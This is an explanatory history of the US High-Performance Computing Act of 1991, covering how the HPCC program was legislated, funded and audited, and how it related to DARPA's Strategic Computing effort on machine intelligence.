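# The High-Performance Computing Act of 1991 as a Precedent for National AI Programs

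## The 1991 Act and how the program was organized

The High-Performance Computing Act of 1991 authorized a joint United States federal research program on supercomputers, software and computer networks. Senator Al Gore of Tennessee was its chief sponsor. Congress passed it in November 1991, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on 9 December. About ten agencies took part in the program, which was called High Performance Computing and Communications (HPCC). They paid for fast computers, software to run on them, a research network, and training for people to use all three.

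People now cite the Act in two ways. Drafters of American AI laws and supporters of the National AI Research Resource treat it as a model. The Resource, which has run as a pilot since January 2024, gives US researchers shared computing, data and tools. Others treat the high-performance computing program as a continuation of a failed attempt at AI, because it took over the parallel-computer work of Strategic Computing. DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for high-risk research, began Strategic Computing in 1983 to build intelligent machines for military use. Both readings depend on what the law did, which was rather less than its reputation suggests.

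### Why the government acted

In 1983 the United States had about sixty supercomputers, and only three universities owned one. Researchers could sometimes buy time at a government laboratory, but academic budgets covered little of it, and some went to Europe, where access was easier and cheaper. Officials also worried about Japan, which had started a National Superspeed Computer Project and whose firms had already beaten American ones in consumer electronics. The agencies that designed nuclear weapons, analyzed intelligence and engineered spacecraft did not want to depend on a foreign supplier for the machines they needed most.

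In fiscal 1983 the government was already spending $173.4 million on research and development for advanced computers, but each agency followed its own agenda. By one estimate, seven organizations were sponsoring thirty-eight separate projects on parallel computers (machines that split a problem among many processors) by 1985, and two-thirds of those projects had a single sponsor.

The Federal Coordinating Council for Science, Engineering, and Technology (FCCSET), an interagency committee under the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), was responsible for coordination. In the spring of 1983, FCCSET set up three panels. Two dealt with buying numerical supercomputers and giving researchers access to them. The third, under Robert Kahn of DARPA, was set up to cover symbolic processing and artificial intelligence but soon shifted to computer design in general. In its June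 1985 report, Kahn's panel asked for better coordination but did not request a new program or money.

The push for a larger program began in 1986, when Gore persuaded Congress to order a study of the networks that linked research computers. FCCSET widened the study to include computers and software, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published the result in 1987 as *A Research and Development Strategy for High Performance Computing*. OSTP estimated that the agencies were spending about $500 million a year on the field. It proposed adding $140 million in the first year, rising to $545 million in the fifth, for a five-year total of $1.74 billion.

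Part of that sum was for "grand challenges", which the program later became known for. The Act defines a grand challenge as a fundamental problem in science or engineering, with broad economic and scientific impact, that needs high-performance computing to solve. OSTP's examples included the design of hypersonic aircraft and the behavior of plasma in a fusion reactor. OSTP estimated that each challenge would cost about $15 million a year and planned to start two every year, so this budget line grew from $30 million to $150 million.

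A second OSTP report, in September 1989, turned the strategy into a plan with four components, and these lasted into the program itself:

- High Performance Computing Systems: the development of new machines, with a target of one trillion operations per second, or one TeraOPS.
- Advanced Software Technology and Algorithms: the software and mathematical methods for the grand challenges.
- The National Research and Education Network (NREN): a much faster successor to the networks that researchers already had.
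- Basic Research and Human Resources: university research and the training of specialists.

The Defense Department was to lead the work on machines, and NASA the work on software. DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, were to share the lead on the network. The fourth component, research and training, had no lead agency. OSTP asked for $151 million in new money for the first year, of which $55 million was for machines, $51 million for software, $30 million for the network and $15 million for research and training.

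### From plan to statute

Without waiting for the plan, Gore introduced a first bill in October 1988 and a fuller one, the *National High-Performance Computer Technology Act* (1989), the following May. The second bill would have authorized $1.75 billion over five years and required a network running at three gigabits (three billion bits) per second by 1996. OSTP's strategy had allowed fifteen years to reach that speed.

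The Bush administration endorsed the bill's goals but opposed the bill. According to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, in its report on the *High-Performance Computing Act of 1990* (1990), the administration objected that the President's budget had not requested the money and that nobody should fix a five-year research budget in such a fast-moving field. These objections stemmed from a dislike of "industrial policy", meaning government support for chosen industries or firms, which Richard Darman, the budget director, and Michael Boskin, the chief economic adviser, shared. In January 1990 the agencies adapted their case to this view, agreeing to argue from the country's need for computing and networks and to avoid the word "competitiveness". The change did not help at first, and the budget office refused NASA the $20 million it wanted for its share of the first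 year.

D. Allan Bromley, the President's science adviser and director of OSTP, kept pressing for the program, and in February 1991 the White House relented. Its fiscal 1992 budget included $638 million for it across eight agencies, up from $489 million the year before, but made no commitment to the rest of the five-year plan.

The White House had accepted the program but did not want a law about it. In *High Performance Computing and Communications*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee in March 1991, Bromley (1991) argued that FCCSET's work "should not be codified in law". Bromley said that the agencies already had all the legal authority they needed, and that Gore's new bill covered only two of the four main agencies and misstated their roles. Bromley also objected that a plan written into statute would constrain research that changed every year. Much of this was true. The program was in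 the President's budget ten months before the Act existed, so the Act cannot have created it. But a statute could add permanence, a duty to report to Congress, and some protection if a later White House lost interest.

The other obstacle was a dispute over jurisdiction between two Senate committees. The Commerce Committee, on which Gore sat, wanted OSTP to coordinate the program, but it could not generally authorize money for the Departments of Energy and Defense. The Energy Committee's own bill gave the Department of Energy the lead and the funds. The Senate passed a version of Gore's bill in the fall of 1990, but it went no further. Gore reintroduced it on 24 January 1991 as S. 272, with 18 cosponsors. The *Washington Hotline* column in *College & Research Libraries News* (1991) called the new version almost identical to the old one. The eventual compromise left OSTP in charge and gave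 the Energy Department its own section, with research consortia led by its national laboratories. The Senate passed this version on 11 September, the House amended it on 20 November, and the Senate accepted the amendments two days later.

### What the statute required

Congress instructed the President to implement a National High-Performance Computing Program with goals and priorities for all the agencies. The director of OSTP coordinates the program and must send Congress a report each year with the President's budget. The report describes the goals, lists each agency's current and proposed spending, and analyzes progress.

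The President must also appoint an advisory committee from outside the federal government, with members from research, education, libraries, network companies and industry. The committee gives OSTP an independent assessment of whether the program is making progress, needs revision, has the right balance among its components, and is helping to keep the United States ahead in computing.

The budget crosscut is the part of the program that later programs have copied most. A crosscut is a combined table of what each agency spends on a shared program, while each agency keeps its own budget. In its annual request to the Office of Management and Budget, each agency marks the items that belong to the program and states how much of the request goes to each. The budget office reviews these lists against the program's goals, then publishes the portion of each agency's request that counts as part of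 the program in the President's budget.

No one at OSTP can move money from one agency to another at any point in this chain. Gore's 1989 bill would have let FCCSET review the agencies' estimates before the budget went to Congress. The version that the Senate passed in September 1991, the *High-Performance Computing and National Research and Education Network Act of 1991*, still let the director of OSTP comment on them. In the final text, only the budget office reviews the estimates. The final text also omits Gore's requirement for a formal five-year plan, which met at least part of Bromley's complaint.

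In practice, the agencies ran the program through a FCCSET subcommittee. It had an Energy Department chairman and met regularly to review the agencies' plans and budgets, according to *Grand Challenges 1993*, the Office of Science and Technology Policy's annual report that accompanied the fiscal 1993 budget. Under the subcommittee were four task groups, which covered networking (led by NSF), research (DARPA), applications (NASA), and education (the National Institutes of Health). The outside advisory committee did not exist yet.

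The second half of the statute assigns duties agency by agency. NSF was to supply computing and network services to all of science and engineering, and to help colleges and libraries connect where private companies did not. NASA was assigned aerospace and the earth and space sciences, and the Energy Department was assigned the testing of new systems and computation for energy research. The standards institute, NIST, was to write benchmarks and standards. The weather and ocean agency, NOAA, was to work on forecast models, the Environmental Protection Agency on models of ecosystems and the atmosphere, and the Education Department on software for schools and libraries. DARPA is named for only one task, work on the fiber optics, switches and protocols of the new network. Congress also allowed every agency in the program to buy prototypes and early production models, which gave makers of untried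 machines a first customer.

The Act's network clause is weaker than its reputation suggests. In 1989 Gore had asked for three gigabits per second by 1996, and in September 1991 the Senate had asked for a "multi-gigabit" network by the same year. The final text requires that "portions" of the NREN reach one gigabit per second by 1996, "to the extent technically feasible". The network was to reach institutions in every state. The agencies had to buy standard commercial service where they could and build the network in a way that encouraged private investment.

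### The money

An authorization permits spending up to a limit, and only a separate law, an appropriation, provides the money. Congress wrote authorizations into the Act for seven agencies over fiscal years 1992 to 1996. Added up, in millions of dollars, they come to this:

| Agency | 1992 | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 213 | 262 | 305 | 354 | 413 | 1,547 |
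| Energy | 93 | 110 | 138 | 157 | 169 | 667 |
| NASA | 72 | 107 | 134 | 151 | 145 | 609 |
| EPA | 5 | 5.5 | 6 | 6.5 | 7 | 30 |
| NIST | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 25 |
| NOAA | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 17.5 |
| Education | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 9.5 |
| Total | 390 | 493.2 | 593.4 | 680.6 | 747.8 | 2,905 |

The amounts in the Act total $2.9 billion, but for every agency except Energy the money comes "From sums otherwise authorized to be appropriated", so it is part of what other laws already allowed the agency to spend. NSF, for instance, could devote $1,547 million of its existing spending ceiling to the program, but the Act did not raise that ceiling. The Energy clause lacks this phrase, so its $667 million can stand as a separate authorization, though Congress still had to appropriate the money.

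The Senate version of September gave $650 million to NSF, $338 million to NASA and $31 million to NIST, a total of $1,019 million, "in addition to" any sums in other laws. Two months later, after a late change in wording, the same three agencies had $2,181 million, about twice as much, but none of it was additional to sums in other laws. The larger total therefore does not by itself show that Congress had become more generous.

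The Act authorized almost five times the $600 million that many accounts give as its cost, and it did not itself provide any money. IT Law Wiki's *High Performance Computing and Communications Program Act of 1991* gives the cost as $600,000, for the creation of the network. Neither amount appears in the statute, which sets no separate sum for the network. The closest amount in the statute is the total for 1994, $593.4 million. OSTP's 1989 plan also projected nearly $600 million of new money in its fifth year. The $600 million figure may come from either of these, or from neither.

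For what the agencies planned to spend, the crosscut is the better guide. The GAO's *High Performance Computing* (1993), a report by the auditors who work for Congress, gives the budget for fiscal 1993, again in millions of dollars:

| Agency | Total | Systems | Software | Network | Research and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | 275.0 | 119.5 | 49.7 | 43.6 | 62.2 |
| NSF | 225.1 | 25.8 | 107.6 | 41.1 | 50.6 |
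| Energy | 100.6 | 10.1 | 63.8 | 13.8 | 12.9 |
| NASA | 81.8 | 12.0 | 57.6 | 9.1 | 3.1 |
| National Institutes of Health | 46.5 | 3.0 | 31.4 | 4.1 | 8.0 |
| National Security Agency | 45.5 | 36.2 | 5.9 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| NOAA | 9.8 | 0.0 | 9.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| EPA | 7.9 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| NIST | 2.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Education | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| All agencies | 796.3 | 206.9 | 332.0 | 118.9 | 138.5 |

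(GAO's own table has ARPA in the first row. The Defense Department dropped the word "Defense" from the agency's name in March 1993 and later restored it.)

The Act authorized no funding for DARPA, the largest spender, or for the National Institutes of Health or the National Security Agency. These three accounted for $367 million, or 46 percent of the program. The seven agencies that the Act did cover planned to spend $429.3 million, against the $493.2 million it authorized for them that year. NSF, NASA and Energy each planned to spend less than their authorized amounts, while NOAA planned to spend more than three times its amount. Yearly bargaining over appropriations evidently determined the program's budget, rather than the figures in the statute.

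Software received 42 percent of the program's money, and the network, which most people remember the Act for, received 15 percent. DARPA alone paid for more than half of the work on new machines. According to GAO, no single agency had overall responsibility for the program.

### Artificial intelligence in the bills

The Act does not mention artificial intelligence, though its forerunners did. In 1987 OSTP listed "symbolic computations" among its examples of grand challenges, a group that included speech recognition, computer vision, natural language understanding and automated reasoning.

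Gore went further in the 1989 bill. One of its stated purposes was to "stimulate research on artificial intelligence", and he spoke in the Senate of "artificial intelligence projects like neural networks". The bill required NSF to place "special emphasis" on AI and to set up joint research programs with industry and universities to develop applications. It defined AI as software and hardware for systems that learn, have knowledge of themselves and their surroundings, draw logical inferences, show creativity or imitate human intelligence in other ways. The definition covered expert systems, neural networks, translation programs and, oddly, higher-level programming languages. The clause was in the software title, the most expensive part of the bill at $750 million over five years, but Gore reserved none of that money for AI.

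The Commerce Committee removed all of this when it rewrote the bill in April 1990. It retitled the section that had contained the AI clause "The Grand Challenges" and gave it new examples, such as predicting global change and modeling turbulence. AI remained in one provision, under which NSF was to provide databases and "knowledge banks" for AI programs to use. The committee had in mind "know-bots", programs that would search the network for whatever a user wanted. Its section-by-section analysis does not explain why the rest was removed.

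By September 1991 even the clause on know-bots was missing, and it did not return. The purposes listed in the final Act follow Gore's 1989 list fairly closely, but item (D), which had been about artificial intelligence, is to "stimulate research on software technology" in the law that Bush signed. Agencies could still have funded AI, because Congress defined high-performance computing broadly enough to cover almost any advanced information technology, but they had no duty to do so.

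## How machine intelligence gave way to supercomputing

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, drew up Strategic Computing in 1983 as a plan to advance several technologies together. He arranged them in a pyramid. Shared facilities formed the base, including a service that made small batches of chips for university researchers. Above them came microelectronics, then parallel computers, then AI software, with machine intelligence at the top. Kahn expected each layer to support progress in the one above it. Better chips would make computers faster, and faster computers would let AI programs handle real problems instead of toy ones.

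Most of what anyone now writes about the program goes back to one history, Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*. DARPA commissioned it and then withdrew the funding before the two historians had finished. They cast Kahn as the visionary and Robert Cooper, the agency's director, as the salesman. Cooper doubted that Congress would pay for a "technology base" and wanted military products with target dates. Congress had in fact made the money conditional on concrete objectives and milestones, according to Salisbury (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*. The plan that DARPA published in October 1983 therefore promised three applications:

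- An Autonomous Land Vehicle for the Army, which would scout a battlefield without a driver, covering more than thirty miles at up to about forty miles per hour.
- A Pilot's Associate for the Air Force, which would advise a pilot in flight and take spoken commands.
- Battle management software for the Navy, which would help commanders keep track of ships and draw up plans.

These applications needed four kinds of AI software: vision, speech recognition, natural language understanding and expert systems. All three applications depended on an expert system, which applies rules taken from human specialists. Existing expert systems had about 2,000 rules and ran 50 to 100 of them per second. DARPA wanted 30,000 rules running at 12,000 per second, a goal that Gwern Branwen singles out in *ARPA and SCI* (2018), a review of the history. The agency also hoped for a single general-purpose system to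 serve all three applications.

The plan scheduled breakthroughs in advance, so one late component could delay everything that depended on it. *Strategic computing at DARPA*, an early assessment in *Communications of the ACM*, criticized the plan's "overscheduling" but found it "basically sound".

### What worked and what did not

The Navy got the most out of the program. In 1986 contractors installed an expert system at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor, where it ran on the same data the staff used. By 1987 it did in ninety minutes work that took the staff fifteen hours. In a history of the three applications, the Good Science Project attributes this success to close contact with the users, since naval officers tested each version and told the developers what to change.

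Speech recognition also went well. By the fall of 1989, a system named Sphinx could recognize a thousand words from any speaker with 94 percent accuracy, at close to the speed of speech. The program's systems still could not handle noise, stress or natural grammar.

Around 1990, DARPA added a logistics planner, the Dynamic Analysis and Reprogramming Tool (DART), which helped the Army move a corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf that year. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that this alone justified everything DARPA had spent on AI under Strategic Computing. Branwen found a stronger claim by DARPA's director at the time, that DART had repaid thirty years of AI investment within months. Branwen remarks that this payoff may reflect the cost of war, or the military's poor logistics planning, as much as the value of AI.

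The Pilot's Associate came close to succeeding. In March 1988, Lockheed's version handled a stuck fuel valve and advised on evasive action in a simulated cockpit, but it needed 180 minutes of computing for a 30-minute flight. DARPA then told the Air Force to stop experimenting and build something deployable on existing computers, but no such system entered service that decade. Carl Lizza, who managed the project for the Air Force, and his colleague Sheila Banks wrote in a 1991 paper that the project had exposed gaps in the technology, which was part of its purpose. Roland and Shiman quote Lizza describing the final cockpit displays as "anything but intelligent or intuitive".

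The land vehicle was the worst disappointment. Its vision software could distinguish pavement from dirt, but shadows, asphalt patches and mud on the road caused errors, and its performance changed with the light. The Army had never asked for the vehicle. DARPA gave up on it at the end of 1987 but kept funding Navlab, a research vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University.

The plan depended most on expert systems that could work across different subjects. DARPA hired Teknowledge and IntelliCorp to build general-purpose tools, but neither company could combine the parts into such a system. Other contractors went back to writing separate software for each job. Faster computers did not help, because the number of possibilities a program had to consider grew too quickly and nobody could write down enough human knowledge as rules.

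The parallel computers, meanwhile, worked as their designers had hoped. The Connection Machine, built by Thinking Machines, had about 65,000 small processors, and by 1988 its second model could sustain between 2 and 10 billion calculations per second on large problems. DARPA had funded the machine to run AI programs, but by 1987 Stephen Squires, who managed the agency's computer architecture work, had realized that it and several rivals were also good at ordinary scientific arithmetic.

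### From machine intelligence to TeraOPS

The change of purpose began with a shortage of money. Congress cut the Pentagon's research budget in 1985, and that December President Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which forced automatic spending cuts across the government. Reagan exempted his missile defense program, so other defense research lost more. DARPA had asked for $142 million for Strategic Computing in fiscal 1986 but had only $104 million it could use. In 1987 it had $102.3 million.

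At first these cuts reduced funding for computer architecture more than for AI. The architecture budget fell from nearly $40 million to under $25 million during 1986, and to $20.7 million in 1987. The AI budget fell from $21.5 million to $19.8 million and then rose to $22.9 million. Squires protected prototype construction, cutting it by less than 4 percent while cutting the rest of his program, including general software and programming tools, by 86 percent. As a result, the machines kept advancing, but the software and tools needed to use them fell behind.

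DARPA's computing office shifted its priorities from AI toward parallel computing after Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, took over in late 1987. Schwartz thought that AI was possible in theory but that the field lacked ideas, which money could not supply. He compared the effort to trying to row to the moon, which no number of oarsmen could do. He argued that DARPA should wait for a promising technology as a surfer waits for a wave, and in the late 1980s that technology was parallel computing. The office's budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. Schwartz still increased funding for speech recognition and Navlab, and he started new work on neural networks, which loosely imitate the connections between brain cells.

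A month after Schwartz arrived, Squires proposed a five-year program to reach one TeraOPS, or a trillion operations per second. By the fall of 1988 he had a detailed design, with a budget of more than $1.1 billion over seven years. A machine could theoretically reach that speed with a million processors each doing a million operations per second, or with a single processor doing them all, though Squires considered the single processor impossible. He thought a thousand processors each doing a billion was the least risky choice. He wanted to build the machines from standard modules so that buyers could enlarge them by adding more.

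Squires intended the machines mostly for work in science and engineering, such as designing aircraft, simulating circuits and modeling new materials. Image analysis was one of the few uses that Strategic Computing's founders would have recognized. Roland and Shiman call the plan "SC without AI". In their account, Squires had come to pursue speed for its own sake and assumed that users would appear once the machines existed.

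DARPA published its last annual report on Strategic Computing in 1988. The following spring, Squires started writing the next one but instead produced a plan for a second phase, to run from 1990 to 1995. He kept the pyramid but moved machine intelligence from its separate place at the top into "software". He also added computer networks, which the original program had left out. DARPA never released the plan. Craig Fields, who became the agency's director in 1989, did not mention Strategic Computing by name when he testified on the budget in March 1990.

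By then the high-performance computing plans in the White House and Congress offered far more money than Strategic Computing ever had. In fiscal 1991 DARPA spent over $17 million on forty-one projects to get an early start on its share. In June 1991 it split its computing office into one for computer systems, under Squires, and one for software and AI, under Barry Boehm, who had succeeded Schwartz. The pyramid had depended on joining the two. Strategic Computing ended without an announcement on 30 June 1993, after spending almost exactly $1 billion.

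### The charge of rebranding

At a conference in 1984, Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, sketched a worst case in which Strategic Computing collapsed, money for AI dried up and "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else". In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, the historian Thomas Haigh (2024) writes that the disaster arrived by the end of the decade, much as McDermott had described it. Haigh also quotes Roland and Shiman's conclusion that DARPA "elected simply to sweep" the program "under the carpet" and turn to the grand challenges of high-performance computing.

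The charge that the HPCC program was a failed AI program under a new name combines four claims:

1. Strategic Computing was an AI program.
2. It missed its goal.
3. The HPCC program took over its people, methods and machines.
4. The change spared DARPA from having to account for the failure.

Machine intelligence was the stated purpose of Strategic Computing, and the program's three applications depended on it. But AI software received only about a fifth of the budget in 1986 and 1987. Veterans of the program gave Roland and Shiman different accounts of its purpose. Kahn wanted above all to build up the country's computer research, many others thought they were working on supercomputers, and some members of Congress had voted for the program as a response to Japan. For those people, the later change of direction was smaller than it appears from the program's title.

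The program missed its goal, since nobody built a machine that could see, understand speech and reason as the 1983 plan had promised. But Alic (2003), in *Computer technology*, a review of the history, calls it "misleading" to label the whole program a failure, because it had so many different aims and military systems take fifteen or twenty years to reach the field. Salisbury calls its record on AI "mixed" at best and considers the successes small for the price. The Navy's planning system and the speech work were real products of AI research, so calling the program an outright failure is too strong.

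DARPA's part of the HPCC program clearly drew on Strategic Computing. Squires, the executive secretary of OSTP's 1987 strategy, had helped write the proposal for TeraOPS machines behind it. Kahn's interagency panel had already borrowed Strategic Computing's pyramid in 1985, adding scientific computing beside AI. The new program also inherited Strategic Computing's parallel computers and its practice of buying prototypes and lending them to researchers.

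The claim is much weaker for the HPCC program as a whole. Other agencies had begun planning for supercomputers in 1982 and 1983, before Strategic Computing had produced anything. An NSF working group wanted ten university supercomputer centers, and a panel sponsored by NSF's governing board wanted a national program to widen access. In August 1983 Cooper told a meeting of supercomputer users at Los Alamos that DARPA's new program would concentrate on AI, and that conventional supercomputers had little use outside the national laboratories. He plainly did not see DARPA's program as an early version of the one the supercomputer users wanted. Ten years later DARPA accounted for only 35 percent of the HPCC budget.

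Not all of Strategic Computing moved into the new program. Boehm had been skeptical of AI before he came to DARPA in November 1989, but prominent researchers persuaded him that their field depended on the agency, and with Fields's approval he restored the funding that Schwartz had cut. His office started small, practical AI projects, including DART and systems for analyzing documents and images. Salisbury writes that the program's AI goals had disappeared "entirely by 1990". That is a fair description of the search for general machine intelligence, but DARPA was still paying for AI research, which had its own office after 1991. The hardware work took on a new purpose and the AI work continued separately, with smaller ambitions, so "rebranding" is misleading because it implies that the same work went on under another name.

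The claim about accountability is the strongest of the four. DARPA stopped reporting on the program and shelved the plan that would have explained its new direction. Roland and Shiman never found a statement of the program's total cost, and Roland had to get the figures through a Freedom of Information request in 1998. In 1993 the GAO noticed what had happened to the AI effort, but Congress did not ask for a review.

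DARPA's treatment of the history itself is further evidence of this. Squires's office had asked for the history in 1992. A later director of the office, Howard Frank, decided that a favorable history would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use an unfavorable one. He canceled the contract, agreed to continue it after meeting the historians, and then withdrew support again. Duke University and Roland covered the shortfall. This gave Roland some cause for grievance, which may have colored his account, but he and Shiman write that they saw no sign of a cover-up and that DARPA's staff could not understand why historians wanted to see the files.

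Roland and Shiman are not quite consistent about intent. In the chapter on the program's disappearance, they write that "None of this happened by design" and that a separate line of research had run into Strategic Computing. The remark about the carpet in their conclusion suggests more intent. Shiman drafted only the earlier of those two chapters. Both statements can be true, since nobody planned for supercomputing to displace machine intelligence, but once it had, DARPA's leaders chose not to discuss the matter. There is no evidence that anyone created the HPCC program to hide a failure, though it did make the failure easy to overlook.

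Recent writers draw different lessons from the episode. Salisbury uses it to warn the Defense Department against promising too much for large AI projects. Branwen blames the state of the technology more than the managers, and concludes that funders should look for methods that improve as computing power grows. All of them rely heavily on the same book, in which reviewers found gaps. Alic wanted to know what DARPA and other agencies had spent on similar work before and after, information needed to judge how much the program changed. In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, Bowen (2004) described Strategic Computing as "subsumed" by the HPCC program with the emphasis on AI removed, and wanted a comparison with the British and European programs of the time.

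### What later AI owes to this work

Computers now recognize speech and images and reason through long problems. These abilities have made outdated Roland and Shiman's 2002 conclusion that AI could do things nobody had imagined in 1983 but could not do what Strategic Computing had promised. AI has also become the main market for advanced computing. According to *Ride the Wave, Build the Future* (2026), an essay on the future of scientific computing, makers of high-end chips are giving up the high-precision arithmetic that scientists have traditionally needed in favor of the lower precision that suits AI. The needs of AI now shape the design of supercomputers, which DARPA kept supporting when it dropped AI in the late 1980s.

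Some people therefore tell the story as a success. Willett and Hoffmann (2025), in *Federal budget cuts threaten to decimate America's AI superiority*, argue that over $1 billion in federal funding for parallel computing and AI hardware since the 1980s created technologies essential to companies such as NVIDIA. They cite Roland and Shiman, but the $1 billion in that history covers all of Strategic Computing, including the expert systems and the land vehicle, and a book from 2002 could not have shown that the funding led to today's AI chips.

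The demonstrable hardware connection is more modest. Branwen points out that modern computers look nothing like the Connection Machine, whose processors each handled one bit at a time. But DARPA's funding did show that people could build, program and sell machines with thousands of processors, and many later parallel designs are related to projects it funded. The chip-making service at the base of the pyramid has a more direct connection. Researchers used it to make the Geometry Engine, an early graphics chip, and graphics processors later became the standard hardware for training neural networks. However, Kahn was already funding that service before Strategic Computing began, so the program supported the service but did not start it.

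The influence of the vehicle work is easier to trace. Branwen calls the Carnegie Mellon vehicles direct ancestors of the DARPA Grand Challenge, the agency's later contest for driverless cars, and doubts that the robotaxi company Waymo would exist without that contest. The vehicle work belonged to the part of Strategic Computing that the HPCC program did not take over.

Neural networks, the basis of current AI, mostly developed elsewhere. Haigh notes that in the 1980s "AI" meant rule-based methods, so work on neural networks went on under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition. Computers were also thousands of times too slow for neural networks, and datasets thousands of times too small. Kahn had been right that AI was short of computing power, but the rule-based software DARPA was counting on could not have used more of it. Neural networks could have, but they were a small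 item in Schwartz's budget.

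## What the program delivered and what its auditors found

The HPCC program aimed to increase useful computing power a thousandfold and network capacity a hundredfold by 1996. The agencies also expressed these targets as speeds of one trillion operations per second for computers and one gigabit per second for networks. Engineers reached both speeds by the end of 1996, but the computing speed was measured on a benchmark and the networks were experimental.

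The agencies overstated their progress. In *Foundation for America's Information Future* (1995), the annual report that accompanied the fiscal 1996 budget, they wrote that parallel computers already performed a thousand times better than the most advanced systems of 1991. They put the current record at more than 250 billion operations per second, which would put the best machine of 1991 at about 250 million. But the Connection Machine had sustained at least 2 billion in 1988, so the true gain was closer to a hundredfold, or less.

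They also claimed a thousandfold gain over the fastest networks of 1991. But by their own figures, the top speed was 45 million bits per second when their network tests began and most of the test networks ran at 2.4 billion, a gain of about fiftyfold.

### The dispute over DARPA's computers

At the request of the House Armed Services Committee, GAO audited DARPA's share of the program and published its report in May 1993. Between June 1992 and February 1993, the auditors examined DARPA's purchasing records and its method of choosing projects, but they did not test any computers. They also interviewed government officials, laboratory scientists, academics and six computer makers, four of which competed with the two companies DARPA had backed.

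DARPA was funding about 200 projects, half in industry and half in universities. It had helped researchers obtain 44 computers from Intel and 24 from Thinking Machines, the maker of the Connection Machine, but had not arranged any major purchase from their main rivals, Kendall Square Research, nCUBE and MasPar. DARPA had paid Intel and Thinking Machines to develop their computers, and its contracts included options to buy early copies at a discount. Other agencies often paid for the machines themselves. NASA, for example, spent $1.5 million on an early Intel prototype in 1989.

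DARPA had good reason to act as a buyer, because ordinary government purchasing could take two or three years, by which time a new generation of machines would be out. But researchers and manufacturers told GAO that two or three copies at important sites were enough to test a prototype. Many of the later Intel machines were finished commercial products, and some went to laboratories that wanted to try applications, such as anti-submarine warfare, rather than test the design. GAO concluded that DARPA could not justify limiting such purchases to its own contractors.

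Rival companies complained that DARPA had distorted the market. Osuna and Weingarten (1993), in *Computing Research News Bytes*, reported that GAO had cleared DARPA of accusations of serious misconduct but upheld the general criticism. GAO's published report contains no finding of misconduct, but misconduct was not among the three questions the committee had asked GAO.

GAO also could not establish whether DARPA had chosen the best machines, because there was too little performance data. DARPA did not require its researchers to report results in a standard form or by a set date, and it opposed a common benchmark, arguing that the designs were too different. A NASA official had heard people call the newest Connection Machine, the CM-5, everything from "terrific" to "atrocious" but had seen no measurements to support either opinion.

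GAO's most damaging finding was that software was "too primitive" to make massively parallel computers useful. Programmers often had to specify how the processors would exchange data and when each would do its work. If one processor made an error, it could pass bad data to the others, and timing errors might not recur on the next run. No debugging tool could trace those errors back to the code. GAO thought that hardware capable of a trillion operations per second was achievable by 1996, but that the software needed to use it probably would not be ready. DARPA's policy was to fund early software research and leave most of the work of making a reliable product to others.

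DARPA's officials replied that they had invested heavily in software and were funding most of the prominent researchers in the field. They had also opened the purchasing scheme to other manufacturers in January 1992 and paid for improvements to two Kendall Square computers. GAO answered that the change had not yet led to any new machines and that upgrades were not equivalent to whole systems. Specialists at three conferences in 1992 had reached much the same view as GAO about software.

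DARPA later carried out six of GAO's seven recommendations, according to GAO's record of the follow-up. It put more emphasis on software, published an online database of results and held a public symposium in March 1994. It never published the recommended list of machines it would help researchers buy, because it had greatly reduced the purchasing scheme and redirected it toward military uses.

Amid the controversy, DARPA removed Stephen Squires as head of the office that ran its computer program. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy protection in August 1994. Larger companies had entered its market by then, and DARPA was working with two of them, Cray Research and IBM. Kendall Square Research, which DARPA had mostly passed over, also stopped making computers in 1994, so DARPA's favor does not explain which companies survived.

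### The first trillion-operation computer

In December 1996, ASCI Red became the first computer to exceed a trillion operations per second. Intel built it for Sandia National Laboratories with more than 7,000 Pentium Pro processors, a type also sold in desktop computers. The Energy Department paid for it through the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative, which simulated nuclear weapons because the United States had stopped testing them.

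ASCI Red descended from DARPA's work with Intel. In March 1988 DARPA had awarded Intel a $9.3 million contract for a project called Touchstone, the largest of fifteen contracts from a single call for proposals under Strategic Computing. Touchstone led to Intel's commercial Paragon computer, and ASCI Red's design drew on the Paragon. Sandia had also worked with Intel before ASCI Red. *HPCC Program Successes* (1994), a list that the agencies gave to Congress, reported that Sandia and Intel had reached 143.4 billion operations per second and taken the world record from a Japanese machine. The agencies credited much of this result to a small operating system, written at Sandia and the University of New Mexico, that used only 2 percent of each processor's memory. ASCI Red ran a descendant of that operating system.

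DARPA therefore deserves credit for the technology, but it did not pay for the machine that reached its target. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, had predicted in *Evolving the High Performance Computing and Communications Initiative* (1995) that a machine this fast would come once a sufficiently economical commercial product matched some agency's needs. It advised treating the goal as "a research direction rather than a destination".

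ASCI Red met the deadline with only a few weeks to spare, using a benchmark that solves a large set of linear equations. DARPA had promised that speed on grand challenge problems, which are harder to divide among thousands of processors. ASCI Red therefore roughly met the hardware target but not the target for useful computing.

### What one grand challenge produced

Ocean modeling shows what researchers could do with these machines despite the poor software. Before the program began, the most detailed simulations of the world's oceans included only three islands and reproduced only the broadest features of the currents. They were too crude to predict regional climates, which depend on how the oceans move heat. Few computers were powerful enough to run even these simulations for long.

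The program gave scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory a CM-5 with 1,024 processing nodes and supported their work on a new model, the Parallel Ocean Program. By 1995 they were simulating the oceans in cells about ten miles across and including 80 islands. The results now showed strong currents along the edges of the oceans, including the Gulf Stream. According to the agencies' 1995 report, these improvements came from better numerical methods as well as the faster machine, and the federal climate research program shared the cost.

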